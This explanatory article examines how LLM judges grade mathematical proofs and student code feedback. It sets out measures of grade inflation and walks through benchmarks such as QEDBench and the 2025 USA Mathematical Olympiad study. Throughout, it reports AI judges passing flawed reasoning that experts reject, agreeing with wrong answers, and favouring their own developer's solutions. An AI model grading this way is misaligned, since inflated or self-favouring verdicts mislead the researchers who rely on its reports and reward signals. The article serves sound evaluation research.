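# Grade inflation and sycophancy in LLM judges: why AI graders pass reasoning that experts reject

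## AI models as graders of reasoning

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) used to grade work. The work usually comes from another model, called the solver, but can also come from a student. Researchers use LLM judges to score benchmarks, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and supply the reward signal when training new models. For reasoning, such as a mathematical proof, a judge's grade is useful only if it agrees with the one a competent human would give. The two grades often differ, and many judges are lenient, passing arguments that experts fail.

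### What the judge receives and what it returns

The judge receives at least a problem, a candidate solution and an instruction to grade. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a correct solution to compare against, and a rubric (also called a marking scheme), which lists what earns or loses marks on that problem. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, call the version with both additions "Full" and the version with neither "Blind". In both versions, their judges grade from 0 to 7, the scale that the big mathematics olympiads use.

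Rubrics can be very specific. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. A solver gets one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument that finds a zero coefficient in the same position in two related polynomials, two for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and two for proving that no such polynomial can have all its roots real and distinct. A flaw in that last proof caps the mark at 5, a minor gap loses a point, and merely stating theorems earns nothing.

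The reference solution shows one correct proof, while the rubric specifies how much credit a partial proof earns and whether a skipped step is a minor flaw or a serious gap. Neither specifies how to grade a correct proof that takes a different approach, so Ma and colleagues told their human graders to treat the rubric as a guide to the expected approach and to give credit for valid alternatives.

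A judge can return a pass or fail, or it can give partial credit, which carries more information but leaves more room for argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on university-level proofs, uses six marks: 1.0, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A mark of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, so the distinction between 0.9 and 0.75 matters most. A proof marked 0.9 contains an oversight, meaning the writer left a small point unexplained or forgot a minor case. A proof marked 0.75 contains a small error, such as a mistaken claim, that does not affect the rest of the proof. The judges first return only the number, then justify it when a second prompt asks for reasons.

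*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as detecting errors, judging their severity and assigning a fair score. Two judges can therefore find the same error and still give different marks.

### Why researchers use judges at all

When a problem has a final answer, software can do nearly all the grading. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from newly set competition problems, converts each model's answer into a symbolic expression and uses software to test whether it equals the correct one. An LLM judge provides a second check, and a person reviews any answer on which the judge and the software disagree. For proofs, the researchers considered automated grading insufficient and had two people grade each solution.

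A proof can't be judged by its conclusion, because the question usually supplies it. Every attempt at "prove that n is divisible by 6" ends with n divisible by 6, whether or not the argument is valid. Similarly, a legal opinion can favor the right party while citing precedents that don't support it. Even when a mathematical problem has a final answer, that answer is a poor guide to the quality of the argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts, tested models on problems of this kind. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on final answers alone, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered o3's accuracy by almost 30% and Gemini's by 8%.

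One way round the problem is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that software can verify every step. But people and models still write proofs in prose, which need grading, and Ma and colleagues call automatic translation from mathematical prose into formal languages brittle. Models have also been better at writing proofs in prose. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a subset in prose, while the best formal model in their comparison proved less than 19% of the benchmark. They add that a private system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50% with formal proofs, so this 2025 gap may not have lasted.

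That leaves human experts, who are slow. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours on roughly 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. Dekoninck and colleagues paid about $118 to have GPT-5 mark 292 proofs, or 40 cents each, and less than $4 for the same job with the open model Qwen3-235B. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reported that cheap open-weight judges cost between a quarter and a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At any of these prices, a team that wants marks on tens of thousands of proofs will be tempted to do without the experts.

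### A true conclusion from a false step

Take an invented exercise. The number n is a positive whole number and n² is divisible by 12; prove that n is divisible by 6. A solver submits this:

1. Since 12 = 3 × 4, both 3 and 4 divide n².
2. Since 3 is prime and divides n × n, 3 divides n.
3. In the same way, 4 divides n × n, so 4 divides n.
4. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, 12 divides n.
5. Therefore 6 divides n.

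The conclusion is true, but line 3 is invalid. It applies the rule behind line 2, which works for primes, to 4, which is not prime. For example, 4 divides 6 × 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. Line 4 relies on line 3 and also fails for n = 6, because 12 divides 36 but not 6. Line 5 then derives a weaker, true claim from this false one, so a reader who checks only the ending will see nothing wrong. Replacing 4 with 2 throughout line 3 fixes the error, because 2 is prime and divides n². Line 4 then becomes the conclusion that 6 divides n, since 2 and 3 have no common factor, and line 5 is unnecessary.

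A strict grader fails this proof. The solver makes two false statements, and the second is stronger than what the exercise asked for, which should have been a warning. On a scale of 0 to 7, the strict grader might give 3, for the first two lines. A generous grader sees a sound plan, a correct half and a mistake that can be fixed by changing a few digits, and gives 6. On the six-mark scale of Gonzalez and colleagues, the strict grader calls line 3 an error and gives at most 0.75, a fail, while the generous grader calls it an oversight and gives 0.9, a pass.

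The strict grader has the better case under that scale, because the solver made a false claim rather than just leaving a true one unexplained. But both graders noticed the flaw. A grader who skimmed past "in the same way" would give 7, and it is hard to tell that grader from the generous one by the marks alone.

### Where the expert mark comes from

Researchers test a judge by comparing its marks with expert marks, the scores that qualified people gave the same work. Gonzalez and colleagues matched each expert to problems in the field where that expert publishes. The expert gave a score, a written justification and a copy of the solution with the errors marked. Two experts worked independently on each problem whenever possible, and where they disagreed, a third expert decided which mark should stand.

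Other groups use more than one grader for only some of the solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 graders, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, and assigned a second grader to only about a tenth of the proofs. Graders could abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain, which happened with fewer than 3% of proofs. Ma and colleagues had five experts, who first agreed on edge cases in a calibration phase. Of the solutions, 41% had more than one grader, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion.

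Experts disagree even with all this care. On the plain question of pass or fail, the double-marked proofs in the Open Proof Corpus got the same verdict 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues turn that into an error rate for the individual grader. Suppose each grader is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.904

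which gives e of about 5%. Independence is doing a lot of work in that estimate. If some errors are simply hard to see, both graders will tend to miss the same ones, their shared mistakes will count as agreement, and the true error rate will be higher than 5%.

There is some reason to suspect this, because most disagreements in the corpus arose when one grader overlooked an error, not from a difference over standards. The same thing happens in ordinary teaching. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions 86.67% of the time, and that when they differed, it was often because one of them had missed a mistake. If every grader misses an error, the solution is recorded as a pass, and a judge that catches the error will look too harsh.

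Experts disagree more when the grading scale is finer. Ospanov and colleagues built 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in correct ones, each chosen to lower the mark by a set number of points under the rubric. Two experts gave the same mark out of 7 in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%. Ma and colleagues report 87.5% agreement within one point. Ordinary disagreement between experts could therefore explain a one-point difference between a judge and an expert on a single proof, but not a judge that marks a point above the expert on proof after proof.

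Expert marking also sometimes involves help from AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics that Ma and colleagues' graders used (the experts found about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality), and GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the ones in QEDBench before the experts revised them. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing graders a list of possible problems in each proof, compiled by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. They found no significant shift in human verdicts towards those that o4-mini gives as a judge.

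### The 2023 result on chat answers

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and its most familiar statistic come from work on chatbots, not proofs. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench) in eight categories, from roleplay to coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. Public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, showed a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong judge matches human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people match one another.

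That result was good for its purpose, but it is weak evidence that a judge will reject a wrong proof, because a judge that compares two answers never has to reject either. Given two wrong proofs, it can pick the less bad one and agree with every human grader, but its choice doesn't show whether it would have passed both. Agreement with humans also varied with the difficulty of the comparison, from 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. A flawed proof and its corrected version may differ by only a few digits, so comparing them may also be difficult.

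A judge of preferences also succeeds if it predicts which answer most readers like better, but most readers can like a proof that is wrong. A bad proof can have the features that win votes, such as fullness and tidy layout, and some early judges were very easily swayed by them. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating items already in a list, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were misled by the padding 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Human voters were also willing to change their choice in 34% of cases when shown a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, which is a reason to want the kind of check that Dekoninck and colleagues made.

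Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader of mathematics. They showed it answers to ten questions from two weak models, in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the elementary problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though in many cases it repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. Having it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then use its solution as a reference for grading, cut them to 3. Twenty cases with a 2023 model are not enough to estimate a failure rate for judges in 2026. They do show that one judge, in one paper, could agree with people about chat responses 85% of the time and still call wrong mathematics correct in 70% of cases.

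The same caution applies outside mathematics. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges on an AI coach's advice to dental-hygiene students. They cite the 80% figure as a finding about general chat. They use agreement among their judges to choose which ones are worth an expert's time, not as evidence that the marks are right, because judges that share a bias will agree on the same wrong marks.

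## Measuring over-scoring against expert marks

A grid makes a judge's marks easy to compare with expert marks for the same proofs. It has a column for each possible expert mark and a row for each possible judge mark, so every proof falls into one cell. The grid below uses the six marks from Gonzalez and colleagues, but the judge and its 50 proofs are fictional.

| Judge's mark | Expert: 0 | Expert: 0.25 | Expert: 0.5 | Expert: 0.75 | Expert: 0.9 | Expert: 1.0 |
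|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | **17** |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge and the expert gave the same mark to 28 of the 50 proofs, shown in bold on the diagonal. The judge marked 18 proofs higher than the expert did (above the diagonal) and 4 lower (below it). The judge gave full marks to two proofs in the top row, although each contains an error and the expert failed it with a mark of 0.75.

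Gonzalez and colleagues plot their real data the same way, with the expert mark on the horizontal axis, the judge's mark on the vertical axis, and a bubble at each point sized by the number of proofs there.

### Generosity, harshness, ceilings and noise

A generous judge's disagreements with the expert fall mostly above the diagonal, and a harsh judge's fall mostly below it. This pattern is less reliable at the ends of the scale. Scores stop at 1.0, so even the most generous judge can't over-score a proof that the expert called perfect. In the fictional grid, the right-hand column has three proofs below the diagonal and none above it, so anyone who tested this judge only on perfect proofs would conclude that it was slightly harsh.

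Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, and it makes a set of excellent proofs poorly suited to measuring grade inflation. The scale also has a floor, because a judge can't under-score a proof that the expert gave 0. A set of such proofs can't show whether the judge is too harsh.

Noise is harder to recognize, because at the ends of the scale it looks like bias. A judge that ignores the proof and rolls a die to pick one of the six marks gives an average of about 0.57 whatever the expert's mark, so its average on the plot is a flat line that crosses the diagonal. It over-scores worthless proofs by about 0.57 on average and under-scores perfect ones by about 0.43. A researcher who tested this judge only on bad proofs would call it extremely generous, or harsh if the proofs were all good.

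The middle of the scale is a fairer place to check, because a mark of 0.5 leaves as much room below as above. The die averages only 0.07 too high there. The fictional judge over-scores three of the four proofs in that column and under-scores none, by an average of 0.23. Four proofs are too few to show anything about a real judge, but the same comparison on a few hundred would distinguish generosity from carelessness fairly well.

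### Bias, pass rates and the two kinds of mistake

Signed bias is the average of the judge's mark minus the expert's. Ospanov and colleagues, who use it for marks out of 7, write it as

bias = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

where n is the number of proofs, yᵢ is the expert mark for proof i and ŷᵢ is the judge's mark. A positive value means the judge is generous on average. In the fictional grid the expert marks average 0.76 and the judge's average 0.83, which gives a signed bias of +0.07.

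Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias. A judge that scores half the proofs 0.5 too high and the other half 0.5 too low has a signed bias of zero, even though every score is off by 0.5. The mean absolute error (MAE) avoids this problem by averaging the size of the errors regardless of direction. If all of a judge's errors go the same way, the MAE equals the size of the signed bias. The fictional judge's MAE is 0.094, not much more than its signed bias of 0.07, so most of its error is over-scoring.

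The pass-rate gap is the share of proofs the judge passes minus the share the experts pass. With the pass mark at 0.9, the expert in the grid passes 30 of 50 proofs and the judge passes 34, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap and the signed bias can differ widely for the same judge. If experts give 0.75 to a third of the proofs, and a judge gives those proofs 0.9 but otherwise matches the experts, its signed bias is only +0.05 but its pass rate is 33 percentage points higher than theirs. A judge that gives 0.5 to every worthless proof raises the average mark without passing any more proofs.

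Two further measures separate the judge's mistakes by kind. The leniency rate, L, is the share of expert-failed proofs that the judge passes. In the grid, the expert failed 20 proofs and the judge passed 6 of them, so L is 30%. The harshness rate, H, is the share of expert-passed proofs that the judge fails, here 2 of 30, or 6.7%. These are also called the false-positive and false-negative rates.

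L is calculated only from the bad proofs, so it differs from the share of the judge's passes that are wrong. The fictional judge passed 34 proofs, 6 of them wrongly, so that share is 18%. This share also depends on how many good proofs were in the set.

L also means little without H. The die passes a third of everything, so its leniency rate is 33%, lower than that of the best judges below, but its harshness rate is 67%.

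### Why a high correlation is not enough

Many papers summarize a judge's performance with a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the marks fall exactly on any rising line, even if the judge's marks differ from the expert's. If an expert marks six proofs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though every mark is two points too high.

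Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, is stricter. It compares the disagreements between two graders with those that would arise by chance if each grader kept the same overall spread of marks but assigned them without regard to the other's. In the form that Ospanov and colleagues use,

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs that one grader marked i and the other marked j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible marks. On a scale of 0 to 7, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/49 and a seven-point disagreement has a weight of 1. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

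The judge that adds two points to everything has a QWK of 0.59, so the measure penalizes it. But the penalty grows with the square of the error, so small biases lower QWK much less. A judge that adds one point to each of the same six proofs has a QWK of 0.85, which is higher than the 0.76 that Ospanov and colleagues found between their two human experts, whose marks differed by only 0.08 on average. The fictional judge in the grid has a correlation of 0.89 and a QWK of 0.83, but it passes three in ten of the proofs it should fail.

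Ospanov and colleagues take a QWK of 0.70, a guideline from research on automated scoring in education, as a conservative minimum, though they warn that it isn't a universal rule. In their broad comparison of models, none reached it even with a reference solution and rubric, and the best QWK without those aids was 0.53. Their results for four judges show why it helps to report signed bias as well. The figures below come from single attempts at grading their 48 flawed olympiad solutions, with both aids. RMSE (root mean square error) also measures the typical size of an error, but gives large errors extra weight. The last column is calculated as √(RMSE² − bias²), the RMSE that would remain after subtracting a judge's bias from all its marks.

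| Grader | QWK | Signed bias | RMSE | RMSE without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.76 | ±0.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.35 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 3.37 | 2.89 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 3.29 | 2.41 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash agrees most closely with the experts and scores slightly below them on average, while the other three judges score more than a point above them. With the average bias removed, Gemini's errors are about the same size as DeepSeek's, so Gemini's larger RMSE comes from over-scoring. Subtracting 1.35 from every mark Gemini gives would still not make it a good grader, because its typical error would be about two points out of 7, nearly twice that between the experts.

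With 48 solutions, each signed bias has a standard error of at least about 0.3. Gemini's +1.35 is well above zero. DeepSeek's −0.69 is only about two standard errors below zero, and the true uncertainty is larger because all 48 solutions come from the same six problems.

### The QEDBench audit

QEDBench, which Gonzalez and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides a much larger set of marks. The team collected 272 problems in ten fields from graduate textbooks, qualifying exams and similar sources, and reworded each one by hand so that models would be less likely to recall a published solution. Five models attempted every problem, making 1,360 attempts in total: Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-deep-research. An attempt scored 0 if it produced no proof after up to three retries. The 48 experts marked the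 results on the six-step scale.

A web search for existing solutions was conclusive for 214 of the problems. It found solutions to 88 and none for the other 126. Experts passed 70.4% of the attempts at the 88 problems and 69.3% of the attempts at the other 126. If solvers were copying solutions from memory, it made little difference to how often they passed.

Seven judges then graded the work: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gonzalez and colleagues prompted each judge to act as a strict academic evaluator and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Every judge graded proofs from every solver, so no judge could look generous just because it received stronger proofs. Some judges graded proofs from their own model family, but tests for self-preference showed only small effects.

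The experts' marks averaged 0.795, and all seven judges averaged higher. Llama 4 Maverick was highest at 0.901, followed by Qwen 2.5 Max at 0.878, Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.856 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at 0.855. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.835, Grok 4 averaged 0.832 and GPT-5.2 Pro was closest to the experts at 0.830. The signed biases therefore range from +0.035 to +0.106.

These numbers look small partly because scores can't exceed 1. The expert average was 0.795, so a judge that gave every attempt full marks would have a signed bias of only +0.205. Maverick's +0.106 is more than half of that. There was even less room for inflation with the strongest solver, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Experts gave its proofs an average of 0.91 and the judges gave them 0.957, an inflation of about 0.05 out of a possible 0.09.

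On the plots, GPT-5.2 Pro's marks cluster most tightly around the diagonal, with a correlation of 0.69. Maverick's marks are more scattered, with a correlation of 0.50, and many lie above the diagonal. So Maverick grades more generously and is worse at distinguishing good proofs from bad ones.

GPT-5.2 Pro scores some proofs higher than the experts do and others lower. Gonzalez and colleagues report an MAE of 0.13 for it, nearly four times its signed bias of 0.035. The MAE is the sum of its average over-scoring and under-scoring, and the signed bias is the difference between them. Averaged over the whole set, it therefore over-scores by about 0.08 per proof and under-scores by about 0.05.

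The judges differed more in their pass rates. Experts passed 67.7% of the attempts, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and Maverick passed 90.2%. The reported leniency rates are 39.6% for DeepSeek-V3, 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 74.8% for Maverick. To check whether the six-step scale was confusing the judges, Gonzalez and colleagues also asked them for a plain pass or fail. The most generous judges, including Maverick, still accepted many proofs that the experts rejected.

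Maverick's over-scoring can thus look very different depending on the statistic. Gonzalez and colleagues compare its 90.2% pass rate with the experts' 67.7% in a summary for general readers, but give the 74.8% leniency rate in a conference abstract. The abstract of the February 2026 preprint reports score inflation of up to +0.36, which is Maverick's signed bias in combinatorics alone. These figures are all consistent with its overall bias of +0.106.

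### How a small gap can hide large errors

By pass rate, DeepSeek-V3 is the judge closest to the experts, and Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as the best aligned on that measure. Its leniency and harshness rates suggest otherwise. To see how they fit together, let p be the expert pass rate. The judge's passes come from two groups. From the proofs that experts fail, a share 1 − p of the set, it passes a fraction L. From the proofs that experts pass, a share p, it passes all but a fraction H. Its pass rate is therefore

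L(1 − p) + (1 − H)p

and subtracting p leaves the pass-rate gap:

gap = L(1 − p) − Hp

L(1 − p) is the share of proofs that are bad but that the judge passes, and Hp is the share that are good but that it rejects. The gap is the difference between them, so a judge that makes many mistakes can still have a gap of zero if both kinds are equally common.

For DeepSeek-V3, p is 0.677, L is 0.396 and H is 0.123. Out of 100 attempts, it wrongly passes 12.8 and wrongly fails 8.3. The false failures offset nearly two-thirds of the false passes, so its reported pass rate of 72.2% is only 4.5 points above the experts' rate, even though it disagrees with them on 21 attempts.

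By the same formula, the other two judges' pass rates and leniency rates determine H, which is about 8.7% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 2.5% for Maverick. The implied harshness rates and the counts per 100 in the table below are calculated from the reported figures.

| | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark (experts: 0.795) | 0.901 | 0.830 | 0.835 |
| Pass rate (experts: 67.7%) | 90.2% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
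| Pass-rate gap, in points | +22.5 | +6.4 | +4.5 |
| Leniency rate, L | 74.8% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Harshness rate, H | 2.5% (implied) | 8.7% (implied) | 12.3% |
| Wrong passes per 100 attempts | 24.2 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Wrong failures per 100 attempts | 1.7 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| All disagreements per 100 attempts | 25.8 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

GPT-5.2 Pro is the better grader even though its pass-rate gap is larger. It makes about three fewer mistakes per 100 attempts than DeepSeek-V3, and nearly all of the difference comes from good proofs that DeepSeek-V3 rejects. The experts failed only about 440 attempts, too few to tell the two models' similar leniency rates apart. If DeepSeek-V3 rejected good proofs as rarely as GPT-5.2 Pro does, its gap would grow from 4.5 points to about 7, so a developer tuning it to match the experts' pass rate would see the improvement as a step backwards.

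Overall agreement isn't a safe summary either. Maverick agrees with the experts on about 74% of attempts, only six or seven percentage points more than a judge that passed everything. Such a judge would agree on 67.7% of attempts, because the experts passed that share.

Some of the measured leniency may come from mistakes by the experts. Suppose experts misjudge 5% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones, roughly the error rate that Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for a single grader. For the experts to pass 67.7% of the set, about 70% of the proofs would have to be sound. Out of every 100 proofs, the experts would then wrongly fail 3.5 sound ones, or 11% of all the proofs they fail. A perfect judge would pass those sound proofs and so show a leniency rate of 11%. The true figure should be lower because QEDBench uses double marking. Errors on this scale can't explain leniency rates of 38%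 or 75%, but they are a reason not to expect a rate of zero from any judge.

### The same judge on a weaker set of proofs

The formula also shows that a judge has no fixed amount of grade inflation. With the same L and H, the gap changes with p, because a set with more bad proofs gives the judge more chances to pass one. The gap is zero when L(1 − p) = Hp, which happens at

p = L / (L + H)

The balance point for DeepSeek-V3 is 0.396 / 0.519, or about 0.76. If experts passed 76% of a set, DeepSeek-V3 would also pass 76% and look perfectly calibrated. It would look harsh on a stronger set and generous on a weaker one. Its gap looks so small on QEDBench because the expert pass rate there, 67.7%, is fairly close to 76%. The balance point is about 0.81 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.97 for Maverick, so Maverick would look generous on almost any set.

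The next table applies each judge's QEDBench rates to sets of different quality. The results are calculated, not measured, and assume that L and H stay the same across sets.

| Experts pass | GPT-5.2 Pro would pass | DeepSeek-V3 would pass | Llama 4 Maverick would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 42% | 76% |
| 25% | 51% | 52% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 64% | 86% |
| 80% | 81% | 78% | 93% |
| 95% | 89% | 85% | 96% |

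In the top row, experts pass 5 proofs in 100. GPT-5.2 Pro passes between 4 and 5 of those, plus 36 of the other 95 (38%). Its pass rate is therefore 41%, eight times the experts' rate. Only about one in nine of the proofs it passes is sound, compared with five in six on QEDBench itself. The judge is no worse in the top row, but far more of the proofs there are flawed.

A pass rate as low as 5% is plausible. On QEDBench's combinatorics problems, experts passed only 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's attempts. Researchers also tend to build new benchmarks from problems that current models can't solve, so low expert pass rates are most likely on the tests that attract the most interest. A judge validated on mostly good proofs may badly overstate progress when most of the proofs it grades are bad.

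This calculation's weak point is its assumption of constant rates. A leniency rate is an average over many kinds of failure. QEDBench fails both a proof with one small, contained error (0.75) and one that proves the wrong statement (0). A judge should find the second much easier to reject. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.2 Pro passes 60% of near misses and 10% of hopeless proofs. A mixture with slightly more near misses than hopeless proofs would then give its overall leniency rate of 38%. On a set where experts pass 5% of proofs, it would pass about 14% if every failure were hopeless and about 62% if every failure were a near miss.

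The harshness rate can also change, for example if a set contains many correct proofs that use unusual methods. Gonzalez and colleagues found that several judges' signed bias changes direction between fields, which would be hard to explain if L and H were the same everywhere. The 41% is therefore a rough guide to what could happen on a hard benchmark. To know how a judge behaves on a particular set, researchers need experts to mark a sample from it that includes enough failed proofs to estimate L. If experts pass nearly everything, even a large sample may contain too few failures.

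## The case that judges are systematically too generous

Researchers who call LLM judges systematically generous claim that judges seldom fail good work (a low harshness rate, H) but often pass bad work (a high leniency rate, L). Llama 4 Maverick fits this description well, with an L of 75% and an H of about 2.5% on QEDBench. The word "systematically" adds the claim that the same pattern appears in different kinds of work and in models from different companies, and that it won't average out over many marks as random error would.

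One reason to expect LLM judges to be too generous is that a judge has to find a flaw to have grounds for failing an argument, but can pass one just by finding nothing wrong. Even a judge that barely reads can pass sound work, so a good record on sound work is weak evidence of skill. The case that judges are too generous therefore depends on how they grade work that experts rejected.

### Olympiad proofs that experts marked near zero

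Experts rejected many of the AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six proof problems worth 7 points each. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) began testing models within hours of the problems' release that March and later added newer ones, for a total of eleven. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts with backgrounds in national olympiad teams or team selection marked the 264 solutions, with two experts marking each one. The olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so the experts wrote their own from solutions they had checked.

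Petrov and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 mark the same solutions. Each judge received the marking scheme, a verified solution, an example of a marked solution and an instruction to make sure that every step was present and rigorous. The table gives each solver's average total out of 42. The bottom row is calculated from the others.

| Solver | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
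|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
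| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

The paper's best-known figure is inflation "by a factor of up to 22", which comes from o3-mini marking its own solutions. The experts gave those solutions 0.9 points, and o3-mini gave them 19.5. A factor that large is possible only because the expert mark is so close to zero. If the experts had given one more point in each run through the six problems, the factor would have been about 10.

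On average, o3-mini over-scored by 14.1 points out of 42, Claude 3.7 by 12.9 and o4-mini by 4.8. That is 2.4, 2.2 and 0.8 points per 7-point problem.

These averages may not measure generosity alone. Because the expert marks are so close to zero, random grading errors would also raise a judge's average. A judge that picked each mark from 0 to 7 at random would average 21 out of 42, not far above o3-mini and Claude 3.7. Those two also did little better than chance at telling strong solvers from weak ones. The experts gave the top four solvers 8.5 points more on average than the other seven. The corresponding gap was 6.7 points for o4-mini, 3.7 for Claude 3.7 and 1.9 for o3-mini. So o3-mini's marks are inflated but also close to uninformative, and the totals can't show how much of the problem is leniency and how much is poor reading.

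The marks from o4-mini are much more informative, but they favor OpenAI's models. Petrov and colleagues report that o4-mini gave OpenAI's solutions 41.3% more points, while Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more and o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. These percentages are hard to interpret. They come from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "OpenAI" and "non-OpenAI" among the solutions 10,000 times to see how big a difference chance alone would produce. An appendix defines the reported figure as the 95th percentile of those chance differences, divided by the judge's average mark. That would measure chance rather than favoritism, and it should essentially never be negative, but the figure for o3-mini is.

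In the table, o4-mini scored the four OpenAI solvers an average of 8.5 points higher than the experts did, and the other seven 2.8 points higher. Claude 3.7 also over-scored the OpenAI solvers by more than the others, 16.0 points against 11.2, so bias toward the judge's own developer can't fully explain the gap.

Presentation might explain some of the generosity. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and o1-pro, the two solvers that o4-mini over-scored most, wrote unusually clear, well-organized solutions. They suggest that o3-mini gave low marks to Grok 3 and Flash Thinking because those models put several solutions in one answer or wrote chaotically. QwQ is harder to explain this way. They suggest that it got o3-mini's highest total because its attempts were simple to follow, but elsewhere they list it among the models whose answers were chaotic and barely interpretable.

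### Judges that approve wrong advice

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) named the pattern agreeableness bias in *Beyond Consensus* and measured it with many more judges. They used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote comments telling the student what to fix. The same models then judged the comments by listing the mistakes in each program, comparing them with the proposed fix and labeling every comment valid or invalid. Experts labeled the nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models, and called a comment invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code that wasn't there.

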